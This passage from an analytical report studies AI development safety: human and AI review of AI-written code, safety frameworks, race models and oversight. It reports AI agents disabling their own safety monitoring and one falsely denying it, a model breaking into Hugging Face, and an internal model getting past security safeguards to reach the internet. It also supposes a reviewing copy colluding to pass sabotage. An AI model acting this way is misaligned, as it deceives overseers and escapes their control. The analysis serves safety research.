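If reviewers simply work faster when output doubles, they miss more than five times as many flaws, because there are twice as many and each is harder to catch. Holding work back maintains the standard of review but leaves 1,200 changes waiting after ten weeks, and a manager with a release date will be tempted to approve them without proper review. Of the policies that create no queue, the last misses the fewest flaws, but it assumes that staff can pick out 60 changes containing three-quarters of the flaws. To do that, someone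 must understand the work well enough to know which changes are risky.

The pressure on human review extends beyond code. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need for help checking outputs.

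### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on what happens to review comes from outside the AI labs. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

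The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, when changes per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. He and colleagues estimated AI's contribution by comparing how each developer's output changed after they started using the tools with how output changed over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the data can't show whether AI caused it. The median size of a code change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces.

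The company's total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviews in total than before, but most of the additional ones were approvals without comment. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

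The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) nevertheless stayed flat or fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if AI had filled the product with code that obviously broke it, developers would have had to remove much of it. But the total number of changes tripled, so even a flat share means about three times as many reverts.

A revert also happens only after somebody notices a problem and decides that removing the change is the best remedy. The revert rate therefore leaves out faults that nobody has found, faults that developers repair with a later patch, and code that works today but is hard to maintain. He and his colleagues also looked for an increase in follow-up fixes and found none, though they could only match fixes to changes coarsely. If people read less of the code, they may notice fewer faults, which could itself keep the revert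 rate down.

This limitation is more serious for AI research than for the customer-support software the company sells, because nobody complains when a grader rewards the wrong behaviour, as a customer would about a broken button. Anthropic's accidental training on written reasoning affected three models before Anthropic disclosed it.

### Handing work to agents

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents at the lab now control part of its computing budget and use it to choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab keeps the agents' reasoning visible to people but has not disclosed how much computing power they control. Because the agents choose the experiments, a person who checks the code of each one could find no errors and still miss that the agents never ran the experiment most likely to reveal a problem.

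Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who created the coding tool Claude Code, has described a sequence of steps in adopting AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as placing the company at the third step and "pushing toward 4". At the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run, other agents start most of them, and people step in only for exceptions. This arrangement depends on a reliable way to alert people to exceptions.

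On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

Staff can't yet rely on agents to understand the unstated limits of a request, the way a colleague asked to finish a job by Friday knows to leave the fire alarm on. No one could list every forbidden action in every instruction, so it is safer to keep the monitoring out of the agents' reach and to require explicit approval for any change to it from a named person who has no stake in finishing the task. The false denial also shows that an agent's own report may be wrong, so staff should check what it did against independent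 records.

Rare misunderstandings add up at this scale. If 1,000 employees each delegate 200 tasks a week, and an agent dangerously misreads one instruction in 10,000 (these numbers are also invented), the company has 20 such cases every week. The number of tasks per employee could rise a great deal if AI replaces the best human researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

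Supporters of AI review can fairly reply that human review was never very good. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without a comment even before the mandate. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but probably not all did. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change, at any hour, without getting bored.

Google also reports a more encouraging result. Its engineers submitted over 35% more code written with agents when they used Argon, while rollbacks (reverts) fell by nearly a third, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). If the total number of rollbacks fell by that much, the rate per submission roughly halved. But these figures come from a product launch, and they are better evidence that Argon writes good code than that it reviews code well. They also miss the same problems as any count of reverts.

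The weak point of AI review is that the reviewer may share the author's faults. An OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first copy's output. If the first copy misunderstands what a grader is supposed to reward, the second may misunderstand it in the same way. If the model is misaligned, the second copy might even let the first copy's sabotage through on purpose.

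Suppose a model's code has 100 flaws, including 20 of a kind the model cannot recognise. A second copy of the model catches 90% of the other 80 but none of those 20.

| Reviewers | Flaws that remain |
|---|---|
| One copy of the model | 28 |
| Two copies | 21 |
| Ten copies | 20 |
| One copy and a person who misses 40% of flaws of every kind | 11 |

The person is much worse than the model at finding most flaws, but adding the person improves the review more than adding nine more copies of the model, because the person's mistakes are independent of the model's. An analyst who treated ten AI reviews as ten independent safeguards would be ignoring the fact that the copies' mistakes have a common cause.

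AI review is worth less the more faults the reviewer shares with the model that did the research, and He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers. A company could measure this overlap by planting known faults, including deliberate sabotage, and counting how many its reviewers catch. It could also have a different developer's model review the work. The Decoder mentions a report that some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code, which would mean the lab already has access to a second family of models. Models from different companies may still share some faults, since they learn from much of the same public text.

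Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people instead, through comprehension audits. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, and the staff responsible for it would explain it without help from AI. The staff would have to understand its design and how the code behaves, but wouldn't have to explain the inner workings of a model that nobody understands. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on such a test.

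A few random audits could expose a widespread lack of understanding but would probably miss a single dangerous project. The auditors would therefore also need to choose some projects based on how much harm a mistake in them could do.

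## Safety commitments under competition: scaling policies, pauses and who decides

A company that stops work to fix a safety problem gives its rivals time to catch up. Several AI developers have therefore tried to settle in advance when they would stop. They have published safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards a company will have in place at each level of model capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, and withdrew that promise in February 2026. Nine months later, it voluntarily delayed its next big training run.

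### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set safeguards for each, much as laboratories handle more dangerous germs under stricter rules. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

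Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026.

| Version | Added | Loosened or dropped | Anthropic's reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for models that speed up AI research | Tests specified in advance; a full assessment after three months of improvements (now six) | Fixed tests may miss new risks, and frequent deadlines crowded out better tests |
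| 2.1, March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating junior research and for dramatically faster progress | A promise to define the next level's tests before reaching it | Capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Protection against theft of a model by sophisticated insiders | Few employees could do it, so the effect on risk is small |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, a public roadmap and outside review | The promise to pause whatever rivals do | A pause by one company could make the world less safe |
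| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | A narrower threshold for faster research; fewer staff see the full risk reports | The threshold was hard to define, and some information is too sensitive to share widely |

Some of the loosening may have improved the testing. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques out of others, such as letting the model reason before answering. Fewer, better evaluations could reveal more than a series of rushed ones. The exemption for insiders is harder to assess. Anthropic made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under that security standard. A company could make the same amendment because it had found a requirement unnecessary or because it couldn't meet it in time.

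Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was a much larger change. In it, the company argues that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

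The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ greatly for models that could dramatically speed up research. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that no insider, including the chief executive, could use such a model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic itself promises to keep and analyse records of all critical development work, attempt ambitious security projects, examine its models' behaviour and publish the results.

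People disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. The employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the old text clearly read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have stated a condition directly if it had meant one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company should not have made the promise if it was not ready to keep it, but he prefers that it withdraw the promise openly rather than break it quietly.

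The critics are right that this is a big change. The old promise was never fully binding, but breaking it would have embarrassed Anthropic, and a manager who wanted to stop a training run could have pointed to it. That manager now has to convince others that stopping is justified, probably under time pressure.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept three promises that depend on its competitors. They remain in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December:

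- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safeguards and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

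The promise for a clear leader will seldom apply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about every one of them. If there were three, all careful, and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all three only 34% of the time. Anthropic expects that it often won't know which situation it is in.

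On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for a dramatic speed-up in research. It based this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. Using forecasts makes sense here because a benchmark trend shows faster research only after the research is done. But Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts, so outsiders can't check them.

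The 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to have specific safeguards ready or stop if a model could speed up research this much. Meeting the threshold now leads to record-keeping, security research, tests and outside review. These could still persuade managers to stop, but the policy does not require them to.

### OpenAI's framework and its August pause

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored models from low to critical in several areas of risk. The company would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

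In April 2025, OpenAI simplified the scale to two thresholds, high and critical, and added a clause about rivals. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might lower its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last condition still allows standards to fall a long way, because a company can stay slightly ahead of a rival whose standards keep dropping.

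The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a model with a critical capability until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026 the company decided that Astra, an upcoming system, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had also just learned that another of its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Much of its research on Astra and cybersecurity also stopped.

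In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. There is good reason to revise rules at that point, because people can improve rules written for imagined systems once real ones exist, but that is also when a company has the most to gain from loosening them. Outsiders can tell whether a change corrects the rules or weakens them only by comparing the old and new texts and examining the reasons for each change.

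OpenAI said the paused Astra and cybersecurity work could resume once it met a tougher security standard, but Axios reports no date for resuming that work or the largest run. In September, OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The pauses show that OpenAI can stop valuable work, but outsiders can't tell how much it gave up because they don't know what the chips would otherwise have been doing. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took the first reports of a pause as evidence that OpenAI was not exaggerating the Hugging Face attack for publicity. He said he would admit he was wrong if it turned out that the company had needed to rearrange its chips anyway.

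### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

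A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, letting it win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.3, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose any more safety, the second team would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

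In general, the leader chooses a safety level *s* equal to its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1, which is full safety. At an enmity of 1, the same lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

The model's formulas also give an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. With *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
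|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information about rivals' progress all raise the risk here. A leader that discovers a rival close behind cuts its safety sharply. One that discovers its rivals are far behind can't go above full safety, so any safety gained in that case doesn't make up for the safety lost when a rival is close.

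This is only an average. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, a leader with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75 if it knows only its own capability. If it learns that the other team's capability is 0.3, it can choose full safety, but if the other team's capability is 1.4, it lowers its safety level to 0.1. Publishing capabilities is therefore most dangerous when the race is close, as Amodei says it is among American companies.

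*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) complicates these results with a model in which the case for regulation depends on the length of the race. If a team can win soon, those who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, which favours regulation. In a long race, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks, because the benefits arrive sooner and the setbacks are tolerable. That result depends on society being able to recover from setbacks, so it gives little reason to accept more risk in building ASI.

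*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, bears more directly on Anthropic. In their model, subsidizing a developer usually makes the whole field safer if that developer takes safety much more seriously than its rivals. If it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes the field less safe, apparently because the stronger competition outweighs the extra care. A company that wants to reduce risk by leading the race would therefore have to be much more careful than the others.

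In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that safety can benefit a company as well as burden it. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". He accepts that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. The recruiting effect is plausible for a practice that demands little of a company, such as publishing a risk report, but there is much less reason to expect it to make a rival give up a three-month lead.

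Competition is one of several things that weaken care in the AI industry. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists others, including founders' overconfidence and the limit on what a company can pay in damages. Even without rivals, a firm worth $1 trillion would have no more financial reason to avoid a $50 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one, since either would ruin it.

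### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate pause or say how fast development should go.

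Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the letter's signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines, five of Anthropic's seven co-founders, and one of Google DeepMind's three. Amodei's name appeared after publication. Sam Altman of OpenAI had not signed, but the company's official account appeared to endorse the letter, as did Anthropic's. Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had not signed, and their companies had not endorsed it.

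Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, thought the letter's main purpose was to show everyone that the others might also be willing to stop. In the race model, each team chooses alone and cannot offer to stop on the condition that the others do. If all the American companies would stop on that condition, the government could hold them to it with ordinary regulation. China is a harder problem, because each country would need a way to check that the other was not secretly carrying out forbidden training runs. Hashim expected the work to centre on designing a treaty, talking to China and building technology to verify an agreement.

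Alexander gives the main argument against one company stopping alone. He thinks removing any single company would slow the field by less than 10%, and that its staff and chips might move to a rival and speed that rival up. He would rather see companies publicly support a coordinated slowdown, lobby for one and work out its details. His 10% is a guess about a company leaving the race altogether. A company that delayed for a few weeks would lose much less influence, and rivals might do the same.

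Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the letter too little, too late. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was more hopeful. Alexander calculates that the letter raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points.

Anthropic gave the clearest reply of any company. In September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and seeking agreement with China while keeping export controls. He credits the White House with recommending measures like the embedded evaluators across the industry and with moves towards an incident hotline with China, but neither limits the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap also treats the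 pace of research as a policy question separate from the release of dangerous models.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. He said that no incident had caused the delay, and that the company would use the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. It would wait longer if it had not made enough progress by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others. These moves are better evidence of commitment than the delay alone, because they take staff away from improving the next model's capabilities.

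Amodei called the six weeks "substantial". They would be about half of a three-month lead, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the lead was that long or whether pretraining would have started on time.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, which is some evidence against the fear that investors always punish a delay. But rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the same weekend and may explain some of the rise.

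Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. If staff had a 5% chance each day of finding a serious fault in the model, they would find it within 14 days 51% of the time, within 60 days 95%, and within 90 days 99%. The 5% figure is invented, and a fault the model hides could take far longer to find. The wait applies only to research on capabilities, so on this description employees could still give the new model other work inside the company from the first day.

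Nolan describes growing mistrust among people who once saw Anthropic as an ally. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some critics argue that Anthropic pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If they are right, a six-week delay offsets only a small part of that acceleration.

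Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay on the same day. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. OpenAI and a rival made such proposals within hours of each other, which suggests they would accept common rules, though neither has promised to stop if the other does.

### Who can overrule a chief executive

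A chief executive who has promised investors a new model has a personal stake in continuing to develop it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members elect a majority of the board. The board and the Trust must approve a decision in advance only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

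That exception is well placed, because a company in a race will find its rivals' conduct the easiest excuse to believe. In other cases the Trust can act only indirectly. It can choose directors, who can replace the chief executive. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. These steps take weeks or months, so they might correct a careless company but couldn't stop a dangerous run on the day someone raised the alarm.

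The chief executive and the officer, whom the policy constrains, also draft and propose every change to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust.

OpenAI's history shows how formal authority can fail. In November 2023, its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep the company intact if it did. A board that wanted to stop a training run might face the same difficulty if staff and investors thought the danger was imaginary.

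OpenAI has since given its Safety and Security Committee the power to hold back a release until the company deals with the committee's concerns. The committee is more independent than a panel of executives, but it depends on managers to tell it what is wrong. Its power over releases would not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

An employee may have to bypass managers to raise a warning. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and choose among recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. The company promises not to retaliate, and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI had used such contracts. Until May 2024, departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement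 agreement risked losing equity they had already earned.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. Large developers may not punish them for telling the authorities or a superior about a danger of catastrophe. Developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the response, and brief their directors every quarter. The law does not cover everyone who might see a problem first, such as contractors or engineers in other parts of the company. Monthly updates are also slow compared with an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

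### What a written framework leaves out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve considerably without solving open scientific problems.

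Governance is the clearest example. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing practices would have scored 75%. Seven companies scored nothing for internal audit, and most scored nothing for having a senior executive in charge of risk. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including a pause, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or could veto it. No company reached 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate. These ratings predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's planned rewrite.

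Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not what they did or how well they did it. A company can act less or more cautiously than its framework would lead an analyst to predict. OpenAI had a published framework throughout the summer of 2026, but its on-call staff still let the ExploitGym run continue in June. Anthropic dropped the promise that might have required it to delay pretraining, then delayed pretraining anyway nine months later.

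Precise wording is still useful, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate". Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law could also encourage companies to promise less so that they avoid fines. One million dollars is too little to worry a frontier developer, but its lawyers may still cut specific promises from the next version of its framework.

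Anthropic plans to have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. The review could show that the right people received and approved a risk report, but not whether any of them would have been willing to stop.

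## What a model of the development process must represent

A usable model can't include everything in the eight cases, which range from the pay of tile technicians to the wording of safety frameworks. This table gives the main factor in each case, where it acts, the kind of evidence behind it, and something an analyst could measure.

| Case | Factor | Where it acts | Evidence | Possible measure |
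|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-PATH fault tree | Whether developers attempt safe goals and containment | Arising | Expert judgement | Which safety measures a project has tried |
| Shuttle tiles | Technicians' schedule and pay | Arising, noticing | Records of 33 flights, and observation of the crews | Weak bonds per thousand tiles |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | How warnings travel, and who stops a run | Acting | One incident, mostly in the company's own account | Hours from first alert to shutdown |
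| Training mistakes | Checks on what the grader sees and rewards | Arising, noticing | Five disclosed errors and a few experiments | Training episodes affected before discovery |
| GPT-4o release | What the tests cover, and how much testers' doubts count | Noticing, acting | One release, in the company's own account | Share of testers' doubts that led to a new test before launch |
| METR's review of Anthropic | What outsiders may see and publish | Noticing | Published reviews, and experiments with inspections in other industries | Errors that outsiders find after staff have finished |
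| Review of AI-written work | Reviewers' time per change | Noticing | Companies' figures, and a study of 802 developers | Share of planted faults that reviewers catch |
| Safety commitments | Pressure from rivals, and who can order a delay | Arising, acting | Policy texts, a few pauses and theoretical models | Weeks of delay, and the reason for it |

Five of the eight cases involve noticing problems, partly because noticing leaves records, such as test scores and review comments. There is less evidence about acting on them, and it consists mostly of companies' own accounts of single decisions. Ranking the factors by the amount of evidence would put testing first, but OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the problem was how they responded to it.

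The cases are also a biased sample. Most became public because something went wrong or because a company chose to publish, and few people write long reports about warnings that worked. An analyst can use the cases to decide which factors to include, but not to estimate how often each one fails.

### Which factors to include

A factor belongs in the model if it meets three conditions:

1. It changes the probability of catastrophe materially.
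2. It varies between projects.
3. Someone can observe it or choose it.

An analyst can check the first condition by moving one factor from its worst plausible value to its best, keeping the others fixed, and seeing how much the total risk changes. A twofold change is a reasonable but arbitrary threshold. Barrett and Baum repeat similar advice from earlier work on risk analysis, which is to find the inputs that matter most and then explain how the result depends on them.

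The second condition excludes the basic difficulty of making an ASI safe. That difficulty may matter more than anything else, but it is roughly the same for all projects, so it belongs among the model's assumptions and doesn't help compare their safety. The third condition excludes variables whose values an analyst could only guess.

Test quality meets all three criteria. The offline tests of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy, so they could not detect it. A company can measure the quality of its tests by training a flaw into a model and checking whether testers who don't know about it find it. The result will be too optimistic if models with real flaws are better at recognising tests than the model with the planted flaw.

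Time to discovery matters too, because staff need to notice a flaw before it does serious harm, and the time they have varies. Anthropic's accidental training on written reasoning affected three models without any known disaster, whereas the attack on Hugging Face took only hours. A model of the development process can therefore combine test quality and time to discovery into a single probability, that staff notice a flaw in the time available.

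Reviewer capacity affects the same probability, but an analyst should still record it as an input because it can change quickly. At the software company that doubled its output, the average reviewer's load also roughly doubled, so an estimate of how many flaws reviewers catch could be badly out of date within a year.

A model used to estimate risk can also merge escalation and stop authority, since the outcome depends on whether the work stops in time. A manager deciding what to fix should keep them separate, because OpenAI's mistake on 27 June was in stopping and its mistake in early July was in escalation. A company could measure both by running drills that send a realistic alert at an inconvenient hour and timing how long the run continues.

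Whether a model should include rivalry between companies depends on what the model is for. A rival's progress weakens a company's tests only when someone inside the company shortens them. If an analyst can see the schedule, knowing about the rival adds little, and the leading companies face much the same rivals. A model of one company can therefore include schedule pressure and omit rivalry. A regulator's model must include rivalry as a cause of schedule pressure, because a regulator can change rivalry by imposing the same rule on every company.

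Outside review has a limited effect today, since METR can notice a problem but can't stop the work. A model could combine it with the company's own testing if both responded to deadlines in the same way. But outsiders don't work to the company's release date, so a rushed schedule need not make them careless, which is a good reason to model the two separately.

A single score for safety culture fails the third condition, for the reasons Kroll and colleagues gave in the dispute over quantifying it. The wording of a safety framework can also stay out, because it changes the risk only through what staff then do. That leaves five variables:

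- how often dangerous flaws arise;
- the chance that the project's own staff notice a flaw in time;
- the chance that outsiders notice a flaw the staff missed;
- the chance that the work then stops in time;
- schedule pressure, which affects the others.

### Yudkowsky's list

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew up a different list in November 2017, after an AI researcher asked him what a good project would look like. His *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* grades each dimension from "token" upwards. Token security, for instance, means that random people can't wander through the building.

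| Dimension | What he calls adequate | Counterpart among the five variables |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in command, including the board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is | Whether the work stops in time |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees to keep key ideas secret, and staff see only what they need | None |
| Operational security | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort | None |
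| Common good commitment | Leaders commit explicitly to humanity's long-run good, and put avoiding harm first | None |
| Alignment mindset | A technical lead who can devise deep safety measures has almost unlimited influence | How often flaws arise, and whether staff notice them |
| Resources | A two-year lead over everyone else | Schedule pressure |

The five variables leave out security, because they came from cases that mostly concern a company's own mistakes. Yudkowsky expects a project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it can't yet safely use to prevent others from building a dangerous one. During that time, anyone who had the code could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and destroy the world. A theft would then be as bad as any failure by the project. Even an analyst who finds this only partly convincing should add the chance of theft or leakage as a sixth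 variable, since security varies between companies and experts can test it.

Secrecy conflicts with outside review, because every outsider who learns a company's methods could leak them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, would make research ideas public, which is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's position. In the discussion of the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, argues that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety arguments. The choice between the two positions depends on whether the main worry is that a careless group will copy the method, which secrecy helps prevent, or that the leading project is fooling itself, which openness helps outsiders notice.

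The commitment to the common good mainly concerns what leaders would do with an AGI they controlled. That is a serious problem, but it is separate from the problem of an ASI that nobody controls, so this model can leave it out.

Alignment mindset shows a weakness of the three conditions: it fails the third because only a few people can recognise it, even if it matters a great deal. Yudkowsky considers it the hardest dimension to achieve, because people without it can't tell useful suspicion from empty statements about safety, and because he knows of no clear instructions for improving it that don't depend on particular people. He wrote that getting it right essentially required trusting him or Soares, though he would not rule out a project with Paul Christiano in technical command. A model should reflect this uncertainty by giving the rate of dangerous flaws a very wide range.

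His standard for resources is far above present conditions, since the leading American companies are, by Amodei's account, only months apart.

Yudkowsky also combines his dimensions more strictly than a model would if it let safeguards back each other up. If a project that screens its staff merges with one that doesn't, the merged project has unscreened staff and is only as secure as the weaker one. A good project must also be adequate on all six dimensions. If it had an independent 70% chance of being adequate on each, its chance of being adequate on all six would be only 12%. Tests and monitoring can partly make up for each other, but an excellent technical lead can't make up for a stolen model.

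### A worked example

Suppose a company trains four generations of a model. In each generation a dangerous flaw arises with probability 0.2. The tests before use miss it with probability 0.5. A flaw that gets through then produces a warning during use, and staff fail to act on the warning in time with probability 0.5. All these numbers are invented. The chance of harm in one generation is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

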